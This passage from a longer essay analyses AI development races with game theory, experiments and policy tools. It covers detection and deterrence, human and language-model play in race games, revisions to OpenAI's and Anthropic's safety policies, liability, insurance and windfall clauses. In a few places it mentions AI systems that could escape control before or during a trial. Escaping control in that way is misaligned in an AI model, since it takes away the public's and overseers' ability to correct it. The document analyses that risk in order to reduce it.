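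Detection can deter a breach even when it is far from certain. In Gan's example, a state gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances in secret and its rival never responds, and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough, because cheating then yields an average of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or just under 2.5. But a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so a government that fears an irrational rival would want a much higher chance of detection.

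The leader's threat to restart is credible in this example because waiting while the rival advances is worth only 0.6, less than the 1.0 from a race. Gan also considered a race with an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather wait than restart, so its threat isn't credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the laggard. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, great danger makes a threat unnecessary because a player gains nothing by cheating, even if the rival never responds. Gan's laggard, however, might still win sole control by cheating. If such a prize is possible, greater danger doesn't always make restraint easier.

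### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assumed that a firm that stops can never restart, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would be too expensive. In their model, the risk comes from advancing the frontier and disappears once both firms have stopped, while the firms keep profiting from what they have already built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm that always believes its rival is about to stop for good. Such a firm is as optimistic as possible about what another step would earn. Once even that firm would rather stop, either of the actual rivals can stop first knowing that the other will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go on.

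In one of their examples, progress makes the technology more profitable and a lead wins a larger share of the market. For two firms that are level, another step raises profits at a rate of 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 and is 0.2 × e^(0.4t) after t steps, so it reaches 0.8 at the upper limit of t = 3.5. The same formulas imply that a monopolist would stop at about t = 1.9, when the hazard is 0.43. Competition can therefore push both the technology and the hazard to nearly twice the level a monopolist would accept. If the firms always split the market evenly, both limits would be at t = 1.0.

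Because of the lower limit, mutual restraint can't help if even a monopolist would take too much risk.

The upper limit can fail if firms learn about a stop only after a delay. The first to stop falls behind, and the danger continues until its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which α is 0.5, β is 0.25, the discount rate is 0.1, and the hazard is 1, so that a race ends in disaster after one time unit on average. Per unit of current profits, racing forever is worth 1.18, stopping while the rival never stops is worth 0.74, and stopping together is worth 10. Stopping first is better than joining an endless race if news arrives at a rate of more than

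0.1 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1/15

per time unit, which means an average delay of less than 15 units. This is a surprisingly low bar. At that rate, the rival has only a one in 16 chance of finding out before disaster strikes, but a safe future is worth so much that the gamble breaks even.

If news of a rival's actions is slower, racing forever and stopping together are both equilibria. If it is faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would prefer to stop second, after seeing proof that the other has stopped. Economists call this a war of attrition. While the firms hold out, the technology passes the upper limit, and when news is fast, the expected overshoot is of the same order as the average delay.

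### Why faster detection can hurt before it helps

A firm may also doubt that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh allowed for a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it sees. A developer sincerely convinced there was no danger would behave the same way.

In this version of the last example, each firm thinks there is only an 8.3% chance that the other is rational. The table gives the payoffs from four plans, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. "Wait for proof" means continuing to race when a rational rival stops, and stopping only once the news arrives.

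| Average delay of news | Race forever | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 |

With a delay of 3.3, two rational firms can agree on a moment to stop, because stopping together is better than waiting for proof. They can also end up racing forever, because stopping first is worse than racing. With a delay of 1, waiting for proof is better than stopping together, so each firm would leave the other to take the risk, and they can no longer agree to stop. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With a delay of 0.5, a rational rival follows so quickly that stopping first is better than racing, so one firm can stop and the other can follow.

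For any given delay, the outcome depends on trust, meaning the probability that firms assign to their rival being rational. With an average delay of 3.3, every equilibrium is a race if trust is below 7%. Between 7% and 26%, both a joint stop and an endless race are possible. Above 26%, an endless race between two rational firms is no longer certain in any equilibrium, and its maximum probability falls quickly as trust rises. At 50% trust, the maximum is 12%, or below 1% if the average delay is 0.5. But for the distrustful firms in the table's last row, the maximum is about 90%.

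In this example, a modest improvement in detection does harm only if firms believe the chance that their rival is rational is between about 7% and 12%. The range is low and narrow partly because disaster comes so quickly and a safe future is worth so much. The finding therefore applies to rivals who deeply distrust each other, and gives others no reason to avoid monitoring. Rivals with that little trust would need either very fast detection or a way to stop at the same moment.

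### What these results take for granted

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also models two players, acknowledges that the actual race may include many private developers and smaller states. The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of firms if each immediately sees when another stops, since a firm that stops knows the rest will follow. Trust is harder to extend to many firms, because a firm that is 90% sure of each of five rivals can be only 59% sure of all five if their types are independent.

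Firms also have less reason to stop if the danger continues after development ends. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh consider this case, the state risk described earlier, by letting the risk continue at the level firms had reached when they stopped. Stopping then avoids only the additional risk from going further. In the market-share example, with a discount rate of 0.1, the upper limit of 3.5 disappears, so the theory no longer guarantees that the firms will ever stop. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* avoids the problem only because its safety threshold keeps rising until it covers the systems that firms already have.

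Both models assume that everyone knows the hazard. Shared uncertainty about it would not change much by itself. In the pacing example, a hazard that is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.0 gives an effective hazard of 0.67, close to the average of 0.7. Roussel and colleagues found that moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence even makes pausing rational in more cases, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed. Disagreement about the hazard is more dangerous, because one optimist is still enough to start a race. A firm that puts the hazard at only 0.4 would rather race, so the threat of a race won't stop it.

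The most doubtful assumption may be that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If researchers need the newest systems to make progress on safety, pacing could slow that progress. Suppose pacing cut g from 0.5 to 0.2. Pacing would then be worth 0.357 instead of 0.400, which is less than the 0.370 from racing at a hazard of 0.7, so the firms would do better to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests letting each player choose how much to invest in safety. That could speed up safety progress, but if the results were public, each firm would be tempted to leave the expense to the other.

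Finally, neither model includes new entrants. A slow, profitable frontier is attractive to newcomers, which could catch up without having agreed to anything. Even a harmless entrant would take some of the profits that give firms a reason to protect the future. In the pacing example with a hazard of 0.7, racing together would be better than pacing if entry reduced the profits of pacing firms at a rate of more than 0.2 per time unit and did not affect those of racing firms. Two firms that trusted each other completely might then still race to keep a third one out.

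## Compare the models with how people, firms and AI systems behave

The developers in these models work out which choice benefits them most and make it, whereas real people often choose differently. Someone who plays a prisoner's dilemma once, against a stranger, has no selfish reason to cooperate, but the economist Gächter cites extensive evidence that people do so anyway, even with real money at stake. Before relying on the models, an analyst should ask whether the people in charge of a dangerous technology are likely to be more cooperative or more reckless than the models assume.

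### How people play a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han had 338 people play the race game described earlier in pairs, with each person in the role of a technology company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who were level split the prize. The winner then risked losing everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser ran no such risk, and one player's accident did not harm the other.

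Domingos and Han had preregistered two predictions. They expected people to play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how they would play. The data supported neither prediction. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reanalysed the data and found that people chose unsafe development 56% of the time in the first five rounds. They also reconstructed a model in which players copy whichever strategies do well. At the model's main setting, unsafe play falls from 98% to 2% when the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%, whereas it hardly changed among the real players.

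The rules partly explain why. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the player with even the slightest lead wins the whole prize. In a race of nine rounds, a player who is unsafe just once against a rival who is always safe gets 110.4, instead of 59 for a tie. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, a single unsafe round carries a risk of only 10%, so the expected payoff is 99. A selfish player who fully understood the danger would still play unsafe in a round or two.

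The best predictor of unsafe play was the rival's last move. When the players were level and a player had just played safe, that player's odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. People who opened with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe more often later. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each extra step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing unsafe. This effect was barely significant, and it lost significance when Domingos and Han left the opening moves out of the analysis.

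Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warned against reading them as proof that one move caused the next. Everyone in the experiment also had a rival, so it can't show how much risk they would have taken without one.

### How groups try to avoid a shared disaster

In that experiment, each player risked only their own winnings. Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, studied a danger that threatened a whole group. Each student in a group of six got €40 and ten chances to pay into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they all faced a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it.

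Paying a fair share left a student with €20. When the risk was 90%, a student in a group that paid nothing could expect only €4, so the target was worth reaching, but only five of the ten groups reached it. One group in ten succeeded when the risk was 50%, and none did when it was 10%.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) showed that groups can do much better if they can talk and know the exact threshold for avoiding a loss. In the experiment, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

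In some groups, the students knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. In others, they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, and a spinning wheel determined the exact number afterwards.

| | Both known | Loss uncertain | Threshold uncertain | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average target proposed | 152 | 149 | 166 | 167 |
| Average total pledged | 147 | 144 | 158 | 155 |
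| Average total bought | 151 | 156 | 77 | 80 |
| Groups that avoided disaster | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold is 150 and the others have bought 135 chips, a student who keeps a pledge of 15 avoids losing €15. Keeping the pledge is therefore the best response, as in a stag hunt, and 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. Including the €0.05 return on each chip, that is worth €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group, but an expensive chip costs €1. This made the game a prisoner's dilemma, and about four in five students broke their pledges.

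The students were still less selfish than the theory predicts, since purely selfish students would have bought no chips. But their generosity mostly didn't help, because any total below 100 made disaster certain, and 16 of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold fell short of 100.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, both firms know where the safety threshold is. AI developers don't know how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous, so they may find pacing much harder. These results suggest that research on where the danger begins would increase cooperation more than research on how bad a disaster would be. Still, groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

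Goodwill probably helps less in a race than in these games. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports another experiment with a shared risk, in which communication helped cooperative players keep investing when failure looked likely but did not change how free riders behaved. Cooperative players' investment can be enough when contributions add up, because generous players can cover for selfish ones. In a technology race, nine cautious developers can't make up for a tenth developer that causes a catastrophe. The two groups that failed with a known threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment did so for a similar reason, as one student in each bought far fewer chips than pledged.

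### How language models play the same games

Officials and executives can increasingly consult AI systems, so how those systems play these games matters too. Pham and colleagues had seven language models play Domingos and Han's race game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe play ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had rates of 22% and 33%.

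OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe in 54% of its decisions, almost the same share as people. But Pham and colleagues found that the rival's last move, by far the best predictor of what people did next, was a very weak predictor of what this model did. Opus 5 played unsafe in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. Its average of 33% implies that it also played safe almost every time when the maximum risk was 60%. The human players were far from this pattern, which is the best one for two identical players because only the 10% risk is below the break-even point of about 13%.

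The wording of the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. Pham and colleagues added one of six descriptions of the company's executive to the prompt, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-taking one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played.

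A model may also make a plausible series of moves without understanding the game well. Pham and colleagues tested this with a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison were not given this test, and may well do better.

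*GT-HarmBench* covers more models and situations, although most of its models are older. Its 15 models again played against copies of themselves, in 1,535 short stories each built around a simple game. They reached the best joint outcome in 61% of cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average was 47%, but Claude Opus 4.5 reached 98% and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast only 2%. Even in the stag hunt, the average was only 57%, and GPT-5.2 reached 31%.

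In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up. If one minister followed Opus's advice and a rival followed Grok's, the first would get the worst outcome in the game. Overall, pairs of different models also did about 6 points worse than pairs of copies of the same model.

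A careful analyst who adds numbers to a question might accidentally make a model's advice more aggressive. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of socially best choices fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. When they removed the story and left only the numbers, models chose to defect in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. An official who asks for advice should therefore word the question in several ways, put it to several systems, and distrust any recommendation that changes with the wording.

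The researchers also added institutions to the stories. A trusted mediator that recommended an action to each side raised the share of best outcomes by 31 points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In Chicken, crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. Models often held firm when told that the other side would give way. The institutions existed only as text in the prompt, so the mediator's success may partly reflect the models' tendency to follow instructions.

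### What developers promise to do about careless rivals

The safety rules that firms write for themselves are a different kind of evidence. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" capability for severe harm until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported an exception, added in April 2025, under which OpenAI may loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

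The condition about overall risk may be easier to meet than it sounds. If criminals can already misuse a rival's system, a second unprotected system may add little to the danger. This doesn't apply to loss of control, because each new system could escape control independently of the others. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

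The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted by PC Gamer, required a temporary pause in training more powerful models if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, in an update that Williams and Freund call the policy's most significant yet (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

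In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

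Anthropic's new promises depend on what competitors do. Two of them cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary. It also promises to make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard a rival adopts, if the cost is comparable, but it will not necessarily delay to do so.

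None of these promises requires a delay when an equally advanced rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic still lists measures it plans to take whatever others do, and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. But its promise to match the others no longer applies if even one competitor is careless, or if evidence about one is lacking.

This is how a self-interested firm in a stag hunt would behave. In the threshold experiments, people usually kept promises that were in their interest and broke the rest, so Anthropic's conditional promises may be more believable than the old one. The change still has a cost. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. Rivals who believe that have less reason to keep their own. (What the companies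 did from September 2026 onwards is a separate test, which comes later.)

### Why unselfish developers may also race

A developer that cared only about humanity could make Anthropic's argument too, and might be right. But good intentions can also make a race more likely.

One reason is that well-meaning people make mistakes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined a group whose members all want the common good and can each take an action that affects everybody. Suppose that five developers could each build a system that would do 1 unit of net harm. Their estimates of its effect are right on average, but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the system would do good, but the chance that at least one does so and builds it is 58%.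 With 20 developers, it is 97%.

The decision in this example falls to whoever makes the most optimistic mistake, even though nobody is biased or selfish. The three philosophers thought members of such a group should defer to the group's judgment, for example by holding a vote. If the five developers built the system only when a majority favoured it, the chance of building it would fall to 3%. Giving every member a veto would cause the opposite problem, because one pessimist could block a beneficial project. In real races, developers probably make related errors because they read the same research, which would make the curse weaker than these figures suggest.

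Another reason is that each side may believe it would be the safer winner. Suppose developers A and B care only about preventing a catastrophe. A thinks its own system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe if developed carefully and 12% if rushed, while B's would carry 20% if developed carefully and 22% if rushed. As in the earlier case, a developer that hurries while the other is careful has an 80% chance of winning, and otherwise each has a 50% chance. The table gives the overall risk of catastrophe as A sees it.

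| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 15% | 19.6% |
| A hurries | 13.6% | 17% |

A thinks the world is safer if A hurries, whatever B does. If B thinks the same about itself, both hurry, even though both would prefer the 15% risk of joint caution to the 17% risk of a race. They are in a prisoner's dilemma even though neither has a selfish motive. If each thought the other's system was as safe as its own, caution would be the best choice whatever the other did, and they would be in the harmony game.

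In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, believing that a rival is less safe has the same effect as enmity. A firm can sincerely believe this, and so can a government that thinks only its own country would use the technology well. But at most one developer can be right that it is the safest. If A and B are both as safe as they think they are, their race raises the real risk from 10% to 12%, even though each believes it has reduced the danger.

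### Whether departures from self-interest help

Caring about a rival helps. In the original invented case, A would do the tests if it gave B's loss at least 57% as much weight as its own gain. People who cooperate with strangers in the laboratory may have roughly this kind of concern for the other player. The leaders of AI companies more often speak of the good of humanity. Concern for humanity can strengthen the case for restraint by making a catastrophe count for more, but it can also make it seem more important that the right developer wins.

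The experiments give more reason to rely on reciprocity than on kindness. People in the race tended to follow their rival's last move, and people in the threshold game kept their word when they had good reason to trust each other. The models of self-interest may therefore underestimate how well a small group of developers would coordinate if they could watch each other and agree on a clear limit. The models may also overestimate how much danger deters people, since people in the race hardly reacted when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%. The participants were students and online volunteers playing for small sums, and nobody has run a comparable experiment with executives or ministers.

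Among current developers, departures from self-interest probably do more harm than good. People who think a technology is too dangerous to build are less likely to run a company that builds it, so the decision tends to fall to optimists. Each developer also knows its own precautions far better than its rivals', which makes it hard to correct a belief that it is the safest. An outside assessor they all trusted could reduce their disagreement about who is safest, and in the example with A and B this would be enough to stop the race without changing what either developer wants.

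## Change what each developer gains and loses

A trusted assessor can help developers that are wrong about each other, but it can't stop a developer that understands the danger and still expects to gain by racing. In that case, economists usually take the developer's selfishness as given and propose changing its payoffs, so that it loses more by taking risks or gains less by winning.

### Why rivals do not simply strike a bargain

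In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the victims of a harmful activity may not need a tax to protect them. If everyone's rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on whatever gives them the most in total, whoever holds the rights at the start. In the invented case, A gains 15.6 by skipping the tests while B does them, and B loses 27.6. Suppose that only A can skip them. B could pay A 20 to do the tests, which would leave A with 80 instead of 75.6 and B with 40 instead of 32.4. If B had a legal right to have A do the tests, A would need to offer at least 27.6 for permission to skip them, which is more than the 15.6 it would gain. A does the tests in both cases, but B pays for them only if A has the right to skip.

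Coase stressed that bargaining is rarely free, and here it would be unusually hard. B can't easily see whether A tested properly, so it doesn't know what it is paying for. No court would be left to enforce the deal after a catastrophe, and a winning developer might be powerful enough to ignore a court. Most of the people at risk are not developers. Hundreds of millions of them would have to contribute to pay for A's restraint, and each could leave it to the rest, as Olson predicted for large groups. Paying developers to stop would also give other firms a reason to become developers. A few rivals might still bargain over the harm they do to each other, but they have no reason to include harm to the public.

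### How large a charge would have to be

Where bargaining fails, the standard remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which makes whoever causes a harm pay for it. In the LessWrong example with a 5% risk, a developer gets 5 by building while its rival pauses and 0 if both pause, so a tax of more than 5 on building makes a joint pause an equilibrium. If the rival builds, building is worth −4.5 and pausing −14, so the tax must exceed 9.5 to make pausing the better choice.

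At charges in between, the developers are in a stag hunt, and a higher charge reduces how much they need to trust each other. With a charge of 7, each should pause if it thinks there is more than a 56% chance that the other will. With a charge of 9, that threshold falls to 11%.

The table compares this charge with two other ways of changing the payoffs. The figures are the levels that each has to exceed.

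| | Makes a joint pause an equilibrium | Makes pausing best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on building | 5 | 9.5 |
| Fine on the developer that causes a catastrophe | 100 | 380 |
| Share of the gap between winning and losing that goes to the loser | 26% | 50% |

A government could also tax the risk at 1 per percentage point, which would come to 5 in this example. A developer that got the risk down to 2% would owe 2, and would still gain 6 by building alone. A flat charge gives a developer no such reason to work on safety, but it doesn't require anybody to measure the risk.

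### When the damage is too large to pay for

Liability doesn't require anyone to predict the risk, because a court assesses the damage afterward. But a developer can lose only what it owns. In the example, a fine of 100 is ten times what winning is worth, yet for a developer with assets of only 20, a 5% chance of being sued has an expected cost of at most 1. Damage of 200 and damage of 20,000 would both bankrupt it, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one. If a catastrophe leaves no courts or claimants, the developer pays nothing. The threat of a lawsuit therefore works best against accidents that a firm could afford to pay for.

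Compulsory insurance partly solves this by making the developer pay in advance. A fair premium for a 5% chance of 100 in damage is 5, which even a firm with few assets would have to take into account. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect its customers and charge careful ones less.

But insurers can go bankrupt too, and an insurer that expected to perish in the same catastrophe would have no reason to charge for that risk. Insurers may also refuse to sell coverage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) points to recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. If the law requires a policy that nobody offers, it effectively bans the activity the policy would cover.

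### Why rivals may deploy at an expected loss

The finance researcher David Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled the moment when two rivals are each able to deploy AGI. The system is worth V to whoever deploys it first, provided it is aligned, which has probability π. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each rival D. Deploying costs I. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

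Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, so it cancels out of the comparison. A developer does better by going first whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

For example, suppose V is 100, π is 80%, D is 500 and I is 8. Deploying first is worth 80 − 100 − 8 = −28, and letting the rival go first is worth −100, so each developer rushes to deploy despite expecting a loss. Tan calls the range of values of V in which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 10, above which going first is better than going second, to 135, above which going first has a positive expected value.

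A smaller disaster might not frighten developers into slowing down, though many people hope it would. If one led both rivals to raise their estimate of D from 500 to 1,000, going first would be worth −128 and going second −200, so the advantage of going first would still be 72. The suicide region would then extend to 260. If each rival trusted its own precautions more than the other's, a higher D would make it hurry more.

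This depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you don't. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, because the race is already under way. In the LessWrong example, if catastrophe were ten times as bad, at −900, a developer facing a rival that was sure to build would still do 9.5 better by building (−45) than by pausing (−54.5). But the payoff from building alone would fall from 5 to −35.5, so a joint pause would become an equilibrium without any charge. A smaller disaster could therefore help rivals that still have some hope of stopping together. It would do little for rivals that expect each other to build, unless, as Tan allows, it led governments to impose liability or share out the prize.

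A liability of 2D, or 1,000 in the example where D is 500, would make the developers wait as long as is best for the two of them together. An economist would normally charge a developer only D, the harm to others, because the developer already suffers its own share. Here it expects to suffer that share whether or not it deploys, so the liability has to cover both shares. Tan acknowledges that no firm or state could put up such a sum when D represents global ruin.

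Tan suggests that developers instead deposit as much as they can before deployment, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit the money if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. This avoids the problem of having nobody left to collect the money, and it requires less money than 2D suggests. The 1,000 would be due only in the 20% of cases in which the system was misaligned, so a certain loss of 200 would deter a developer equally well. A developer might still consider 200 a fair price for winning everything, so he would also give the loser a share of the prize.

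### Regulating a danger that nobody can measure

Every charge discussed so far depends on someone's estimate of the risk. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology while people are still learning whether it is harmful. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. After a disaster, some of the sectors that switched can't go back.

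Each year without a disaster makes it slightly less likely that one is coming. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, a 10% chance that it arrives in any given year. After ten years without one, the chance that it is coming falls to 26%. Sectors should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage.

Faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. A sector should switch only if the harm it could suffer exceeds its output by less than a certain margin. At any moment, that margin is proportional to the discount rate minus the new technology's growth rate. With a discount rate of 15%, raising growth from 5% to 10% halves the margin. Damage grows with the technology's power, while a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In the early years, however, faster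 growth also improves the technology sooner, which can outweigh this effect.

Firms that bear only part of the harm adopt the technology too fast, and perhaps in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax generally can't correct the order, but a different tax for each sector can. If that is impractical, a government can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. Their model has no rival developers and assumes the economy keeps producing after a disaster, so it is more useful for deciding where to allow AI than for stopping a race to build it.

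Guerreiro and colleagues consider a regulator who doesn't know what the developer believes. Suppose the regulator thinks a system has a 10% chance of doing 100 in harm, and the developer thinks the chance is 1%. The developer would expect a fine equal to the harm to cost it only 1, instead of the 10 that the regulator intends. A fine of 1,000 would raise that expected cost to 10. But a developer who agreed with the regulator would expect the larger fine to cost it 100, and might abandon a useful product. The regulator therefore can't set the right fine without knowing what the developer believes.

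They propose replacing the tax with two decisions by the regulator. The regulator first either allows a full release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it approves or withdraws the system based on the results. Neither decision depends on the developer's beliefs. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted trials of this kind since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015. Guerreiro and colleagues also consider Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which no regulator ordered, to be such a trial.

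The best policy depends on the details of the model. In the 2023 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither approval nor testing was enough, and that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the ideal if tests were cheap. The 2026 model has only one developer, and harm to the public is proportional to the number of users, so a small trial is fairly safe. That assumption about harm is reasonable for fraud or political polarisation, but not for a system that could escape control before or during the trial.

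### Giving the loser a share of the prize

A government or a contract can also make losing less bad by having the winner share the gains. In the LessWrong example, winning is worth 20 more than losing. If the winner has to hand over 26% of that gap, or about 5.3, building alone is worth 0.95 × (10 − 5.3) − 4.5, or roughly 0, and a joint pause becomes an equilibrium. At 50%, winning and losing are worth the same, so nobody has a reason to race, even against a rival that does. In Tan's example, where the rival is sure to deploy, the loser similarly has to receive 48% of the prize.

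The best-known proposal of this kind is the windfall clause. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested that AI firms bind themselves in advance to donate part of any extreme profits, such as profits above 1% of the world's economic output. A shorter paper with the same title by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) sketched a schedule that works like an income tax:

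| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in that bracket to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A firm with annual profits of $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe $488 billion a year, a little under 10% of its profits. Promising this now has a much lower expected cost, which O'Keefe and colleagues put at about $650 million in present value for a firm with a 1% chance of such profits by 2060. That is roughly one and a half times what the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

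In the LessWrong example, the winner must give up 5.3 of the 10 that winning is worth, which is more than half. This schedule would never take as much as half, even if all of that value were profit. The original proposal was meant to spread wealth rather than prevent a race, so this is not a flaw in it.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tested a stronger clause in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Firms decide whether to sign before anyone knows who is ahead. The winner gives away part of the prize, so winning and losing differ less, which has the same effect as lower enmity. With two firms, an enmity of 0.5, a µ of 2 and public capabilities, the chance of disaster is 23% without a clause and zero if the firms pledge the entire prize. The paper's formulas imply that both firms would sign even this pledge if they valued a donated dollar at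 58 cents or more. With five firms, the risk without a clause is 45%, and all five would sign the full pledge if they valued a donated dollar at 33 cents or more.

A leader may also want to sign a clause after it knows how its capability compares with its rival's. In the earlier case, the leader's capability is 1.5, its rival's is 1.2 and enmity is 1. When both firms know this, the leader cuts its safety to 30%. Suppose it values a donated dollar at 60 cents. If both firms pledge 80% of the prize, the runner-up gains less by cutting safety, so the leader can be completely safe without being overtaken. Its expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.68. But a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without a clause gains nothing from signing one.

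In Bova and colleagues' design, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm gives up anything alone, but any one firm can block it by refusing. A firm that did not care about good causes would refuse, since it would rather accept a 23% risk than give everything away. It might sign if the money went to the losing firms instead of to charity, though competition law could prevent this.

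The clause also depends on the winner actually paying, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with a large enough windfall might be able to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. States face a further difficulty, because military supremacy is much harder to divide than profits.

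### Trading discoveries for restraint

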